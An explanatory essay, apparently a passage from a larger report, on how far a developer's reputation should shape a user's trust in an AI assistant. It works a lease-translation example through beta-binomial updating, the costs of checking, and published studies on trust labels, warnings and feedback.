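A strong first impression matters less if people quickly drop it when a system makes mistakes. *The Impact of Developer Reputation and Expertise on Dynamic Development of Trust*, a thesis from the Thapar Institute in India, measured people's trust in an automated trading system at four points. Trust was higher when information about the developer's reputation was consistent, and it fell when the system made errors. Novices' trust rose and fell the most, and it recovered after an update improved the system. Trust was steadier and matched the system's performance better among people who knew about finance.

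But when the errors continued, people agreed with the system's recommendations more often even though they trusted it less. If the tenant reacts the same way, she might doubt the famous assistant after finding a few mistakes but keep using it.

### Does reputation matter less than people think?

Reputation seems at first to matter little in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey. Students' ratings of ChatGPT's reputation correlated at only 0.23 with their overall trust in it, compared with 0.55 for its perceived expertise. In a model that used seven qualities together to predict trust, reputation added nothing to the prediction.

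The name may still have influenced students' trust. Suppose a student trusts ChatGPT because she thinks it is knowledgeable, and thinks so because OpenAI is famous. Holding perceived expertise fixed removes this effect of fame from the analysis. Every student also rated the same product, so the survey can't show how much they would have trusted the same answers from an unknown firm. Two-thirds of the students were in computer science, and other people may rely on reputation more.

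### How to tell a shortcut from a mistake

A student who knows nothing else about two systems has good reason to expect more from Meta's advanced model than from a graduate student's basic one, although Chu and colleagues describe their students' judgement as biased. Trained people had written the feedback, so it was reasonably good in both groups. The students who made a mistake may have been those who ignored good advice because it seemed to come from a basic model.

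To find out whether people give a name too much weight, researchers would have to vary the name and the real accuracy separately. They could show English speakers translations of Finnish leases, half of them under a famous laboratory's name and half under an unknown firm's. Under each name, some people would get a system that translates 60% of clauses correctly and others one that gets 90% right. Everyone would then estimate how many clauses in 100 were correct. The average estimates might look like this invented example:

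| | 60% really correct | 90% really correct |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name | 84 | 86 |
| Unknown name | 68 | 70 |

Here the name changes people's estimates by 16 points, while a 30-point difference in accuracy changes them by only 2. To judge whether 16 points is the right amount, the researchers would also have to test real assistants from famous and unknown developers on the same kind of lease. If the famous developers' assistants were 6 points more accurate on average, people would be giving the name 10 points too much. A gap of 16 points would mean people have it about right, and a gap of 25 would mean they give the name too little weight.

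Each participant should see only one or two systems. The experiment assigns names independently of accuracy, so people who saw dozens of systems could learn to ignore a name that is useful in the real world.

None of the studies above did all of this. Chu and colleagues changed the description but never the accuracy, and Liu and colleagues used the same model throughout. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) varied the model but hid the names, asking 117 people to rate texts from four models. The Thapar thesis comes closest, since it looked at both reputation and errors, but it varied whether the information about the developer was consistent, not whether the developer was famous or unknown. It would also take a separate test to find out how much better well-regarded developers' trading systems are.

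Arena could easily run part of the experiment by showing half its voters the models' names before they vote. Comparing their votes with the blind votes would show how much the names change people's preferences, but not whether they make people's choices more accurate.

Researchers could also copy the aspirin study and look at what experts choose for themselves. If AI engineers often used little-known assistants for their own letters and contracts while everyone else paid extra for well-known ones, that would suggest ordinary users overrate famous names.

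## How much should the name change your estimate?

Even if people overrate famous names, the tenant shouldn't ignore the developer's name completely. She can use the developer's reputation as a first estimate of how often the assistant will be right, and revise it as she sees answers that someone has checked. She can collect some by giving the assistant a Finnish lease that already has a reliable English translation and comparing the two translations clause by clause.

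### Counting the name as answers

Suppose the developer's models get 85% right on average on tasks like hers, and the assistant then gets 35 of 50 test clauses right, or 70%. Her new estimate should fall between the two figures, because each leaves out the evidence behind the other.

The beta-binomial rule treats the name as a batch of earlier answers, which puts the estimate between the one based on the name alone and the one based on the test alone. If the name is worth 12 answers, she counts about 10 of them as right. Adding the 35 right answers out of 50 on the test gives 45 right out of 62, or about 73%.

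estimate = (name's worth × first estimate + right answers in test) ÷ (name's worth + all answers in test)

The adding works because the rule uses a beta distribution to describe the tenant's first beliefs about the assistant's true accuracy, *p*. The plausibility of each value of *p* from 0 to 1 is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the imaginary batch.

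An assistant with accuracy *p* produces a particular run of 35 right and 15 wrong answers with probability *p*^35 × (1−*p*)^15. She accounts for the test by multiplying the plausibility of each *p* by that probability. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so *a* grows by 35 and *b* by 15. The average of a beta distribution is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which is the share of right answers in the combined batch.

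The figure of 12 comes from how much the developer's models differ from one another. If every one of them scored exactly 85%, the name would settle the matter. If they were scattered widely, it would tell her little. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For a beta distribution, it fixes the size of the batch:

name's worth = average × (1 − average) ÷ standard deviation² − 1

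With a standard deviation of 10 points, this gives 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.01 − 1, or about 12. The worth falls quickly as the spread widens:

| Standard deviation between the developer's models | Answers the name is worth | Estimate after 35 right out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | 78% |
| 10 points | 12 | 73% |
| 15 points | 5 | 71% |
| 20 points | 2 | 71% |

Large and small models from one developer can score very differently, so the wider spreads may often be the realistic ones. If the developer's large models average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, knowing the exact model is worth about 35 answers, three times as much as knowing only the developer.

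For a firm she has never heard of, the tenant could start with one right answer and one wrong one, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible. The same test would then give 36 out of 52, or 69%. After only 50 clauses, her estimate for the famous firm would be just four points higher.

She should still allow for luck. In the original example, the true accuracy probably lies between about 61% and 83%. The textbook margin of error works badly for small tests and shrinks to zero if a model gets everything right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends intervals based on the beta distribution instead, or the similar Wilson score interval.

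The tenant may already be giving the name more weight than she realises. She can check by asking herself how far one wrong answer would lower her estimate. If she starts at 85% and the name is worth 12 answers, her estimate should fall to about 78%. If it would fall only to 84%, she is giving the name the weight of 84 answers. Biswas and colleagues used questions like this to measure how firmly people held their first beliefs about an assistant.

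### After an update or on a new task

The 73% estimate now rests on 62 answers, real and imaginary, and has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. An update adds uncertainty of its own. If updates typically move accuracy by 10 points, and are as likely to raise it as to lower it, the two uncertainties combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(5.6² + 10²) ≈ 11.5 points

The formula then puts the name's worth at about 14 answers. The tenant can keep 73% as her estimate, but she should be only as confident in it as if it came from 14 answers instead of 62. If updates typically change accuracy by only 3 points, the evidence is still worth about 48 answers.

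An unfamiliar task can change both the average and the spread of the estimate. Suppose the developer earned its 85% on English contracts. The tenant might guess 75% for Finnish ones, with a standard deviation of 20 points because she is much less sure. The name now counts as much as about four test answers. If the assistant gets six of ten Finnish clauses right, her estimate falls to 64%, so even a very short test outweighs the name.

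### Failures too rare to test for

The tenant can learn from fifty clauses that an assistant is worse than its name suggests, but not that it never does anything dangerous. If a model does harm in a share *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 3%, all of 100 conversations will be harmless about one time in 20. Seeing no harm in 100 conversations therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

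After *n* conversations with no harm, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the tenant would need 300,000 harmless conversations, which would take her 300 years at 1,000 a year.

The tenant therefore has to rely much more on reputation. Suppose a developer's models do harm in one conversation in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of the same size. By the same formula, the name counts for as much as about 1,000 conversations. If the tenant had a hundred clean conversations, her estimate would fall only to about one in 1,100. The name outweighs her tests ten to one here, whereas her 50 clauses outweighed it four to one on accuracy.

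But someone has to measure that average and spread, and the tenant can't check whether they did it well. She depends on outside testers, and on developer practices such as monitoring models in use and reporting what goes wrong.

Testers can make rare failures easier to count by putting a model in situations that encourage misbehavior, as Gray Swan does. But the failure rate in those tests isn't the failure rate in ordinary lease translation.

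### When to check

An estimate is useful if it helps the tenant decide whether to pay for a check. She should skip the check only when

chance of error × cost of error < cost of check

Suppose her estimate of 73% is correct and applies to two documents. One is a note from the landlord about recycling. A wrong translation would waste €5 worth of her time, and looking up the rules would take €2 worth. The other is the notice clause in her lease. A wrong translation would cost her an extra month's rent of €1,000, and a professional translator charges €200.

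| | Recycling note | Notice clause |
|---|---|---|
| Check if the chance of error is above | 40% | 20% |
| Average loss without a check, if the assistant is 73% accurate | €1.35 | €270 |
| Average loss she would expect if she believed 85% | €0.75 | €150 |
| Cost of a check | €2 | €200 |

She should skip the check on the recycling note and pay the translator to check the lease. If she had relied on the developer's name alone and estimated 85%, she would have skipped both checks. Her decision on the recycling note would have been the same, but on the lease she would have saved €200 and lost €270 on average, because 27 of every 100 tenants who made that choice would lose a month's rent.

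An advertising campaign that raised her trust by 12 points on every task would do the same damage. It would cost her €70 on the lease and wouldn't improve her decision about the recycling note, which was already right. Lowering her trust on every task wouldn't help either. If she believed the assistant was only 55% accurate, she would check the recycling note too, spending €2 to avoid an average loss of €1.35.

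*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's decisions to rely on a model depend on how often they think it is right, how often they think they would be right themselves, and what is at stake. A developer's name bears only on how often the model is right, so the tenant has to judge their own accuracy and the stakes without it.

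The rule assumes that a check catches every error. A second assistant costs almost nothing, but it might share most of the first one's mistakes and catch only one in five. In that case, agreement between the two would lower the chance of error only from 27% to about 23%, so she should still pay the translator. The rule also uses the average loss, and a tenant who couldn't afford to lose €1,000 might reasonably pay for a check even when that average was below €200.

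### What other evidence adds

The tenant doesn't have to choose between a developer's name and a test of her own.

| Evidence | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the user's own task | Measures what she needs to know | Takes time, and is too small to find rare failures |
| Independent evaluation | Puts many questions to every developer's models | The questions may not resemble hers, and developers can train for them |
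| Pinned version | Keeps old test results relevant | Keeps old faults, and she has to trust that the version hasn't changed |
| Incident record | Can reveal failures that no test looked for | Depends on who notices and who reports |
| Warranty | Covers some of her loss and gives the developer a reason to be careful | Pays only if she discovers the error, and may have a low limit |
| Audit | Can examine practices and internal evidence | Goes out of date, and depends on the auditor's access and independence |

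Unlike the rest, a warranty can change how much an error would cost her as well as how likely she thinks one is. If the developer promised to pay the full €1,000 for a wrong notice period, she could sensibly skip the translator even at 73%, provided she was sure to discover the mistake and get the money. A refund of a €20 subscription wouldn't change her decision.

Pinning the version doesn't change her estimate at first, but without it, the next update would reduce her evidence from the equivalent of 62 answers to 14.

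The public often learns of audits through certificates or labels, which don't always affect people as intended. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study, while other labels, including AI certificates, had no effect. There seem to be no experiments on whether warranties or incident records help people judge AI systems.

### What an interface could show

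A more useful label than a brand mark would give the model and version, its accuracy on the user's kind of task, and the test date. For example, the tenant could read that the version released on October 3 got 36 of 50 Finnish lease clauses right (72%) on October 10. She could use the number of clauses to judge how much weight the 72% deserves, and the dates to check whether the test came before or after the last update.

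Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a system that sorts prompts from Chatbot Arena into 30 types of task and calculates how often each model wins the vote on each type. The system shows the user these win rates when it picks a model, and brings in a second model on tasks where voters often declare a tie. Gu hasn't tested the design on users, and warns that a high win rate could itself make people rely on a model too much. Win rates also reflect which answer voters prefer, which isn't always the most accurate one.

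A model's stated confidence would be easier to display, but *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting it as a probability unless someone has validated it for that task and setting.

Recent experiments give little reason to expect a label alone to calibrate people's trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) told 418 people in Britain how accurate a skin-cancer classifier was, then had them judge 15 of its predictions. Some had first seen examples of confident or unconfident predictions, which made no reliable difference. Others also learned that blurring or rotating a photo could change the result, which had inconsistent effects. People's trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

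But those participants never found out which predictions were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that matters. Participants answered difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

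When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them no more often than the unreliable one (38% versus 48%). People's reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Like the group without feedback, the tenant doesn't get to see the correct answer.

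A warning that lowers trust may not improve decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with detailed cards about the risks of using AI for health information. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but people felt no more confident about when to rely on the AI. Those who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who least liked analytical thinking lost some. The study measured people's confidence but didn't test whether their judgement improved.

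Two other studies looked more directly at what people did:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. The two more severe ones slightly lowered trust in a flattering AI system, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them.
- *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. Trust fell, but reliance didn't change significantly. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

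Some displays may make matters worse. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), answers with citations earned more trust even when the citations were random. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertainty in the links between ideas led people to check less themselves.

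The largest of these experiments also found that people can tell little about an answer's accuracy from reading it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of whom did the work at Meta, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated correct answers only 0.15 points more accurate than incorrect ones. Labeling an answer high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised its rating by the same amount, whether or not the answer was right.

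People who saw an indicator often trusted the AI about as much as people who saw none, and the small differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In separate interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer.

None of these studies tested a label that gives the version, task accuracy and test date together, so such a label might do better. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest adding feedback. A translation app could first show the user the model's translations of ten clauses from a lease with a known translation, ask her which ones the model got right, and then show her the answers. This might give her a better sense of how convincing a wrong translation can look before she translates her own lease.

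### Who will do the testing?

One objection is that most people won't test anything. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, only 14 said they always verified answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest were somewhere in between.

Records of real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations. Users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. That figure includes weak checks, such as asking the same assistant "Are you sure?", but excludes anything users looked up elsewhere. The assistants didn't make checking easy. About 32% of their answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

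Skipping the test can be sensible. Suppose it costs €500 to have a Finnish speaker mark 50 clauses. In the example above, the test saved the tenant €70 by changing her mind about the translator, so she would have lost €430 if she had paid for it herself. A tenants' association with 100 members in her position could pay the €500 once and save them €7,000 in total. Employers, consumer groups and companies that build apps on other developers' models can spread the cost in the same way.

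Chishti and colleagues describe how an app company might check a model update. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks any update that fails one of the groups, since a single overall score could hide that failure. In their small trial with Claude models, code for logins and databases mostly held steady from version to version, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke.

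A small number of tests can still miss rare failures. One of the example rules allows no security violations, but a system with none in 25 tests could have a true violation rate as high as about 11%.

Members of the tenants' association would also be relying on the association's name instead of the laboratory's. They could more easily check whether that name deserves their trust if the association published its test clauses, the model's answers and the date of the test. It should still keep some clauses private, so that developers can't train on them, and replace the published ones from time to time.
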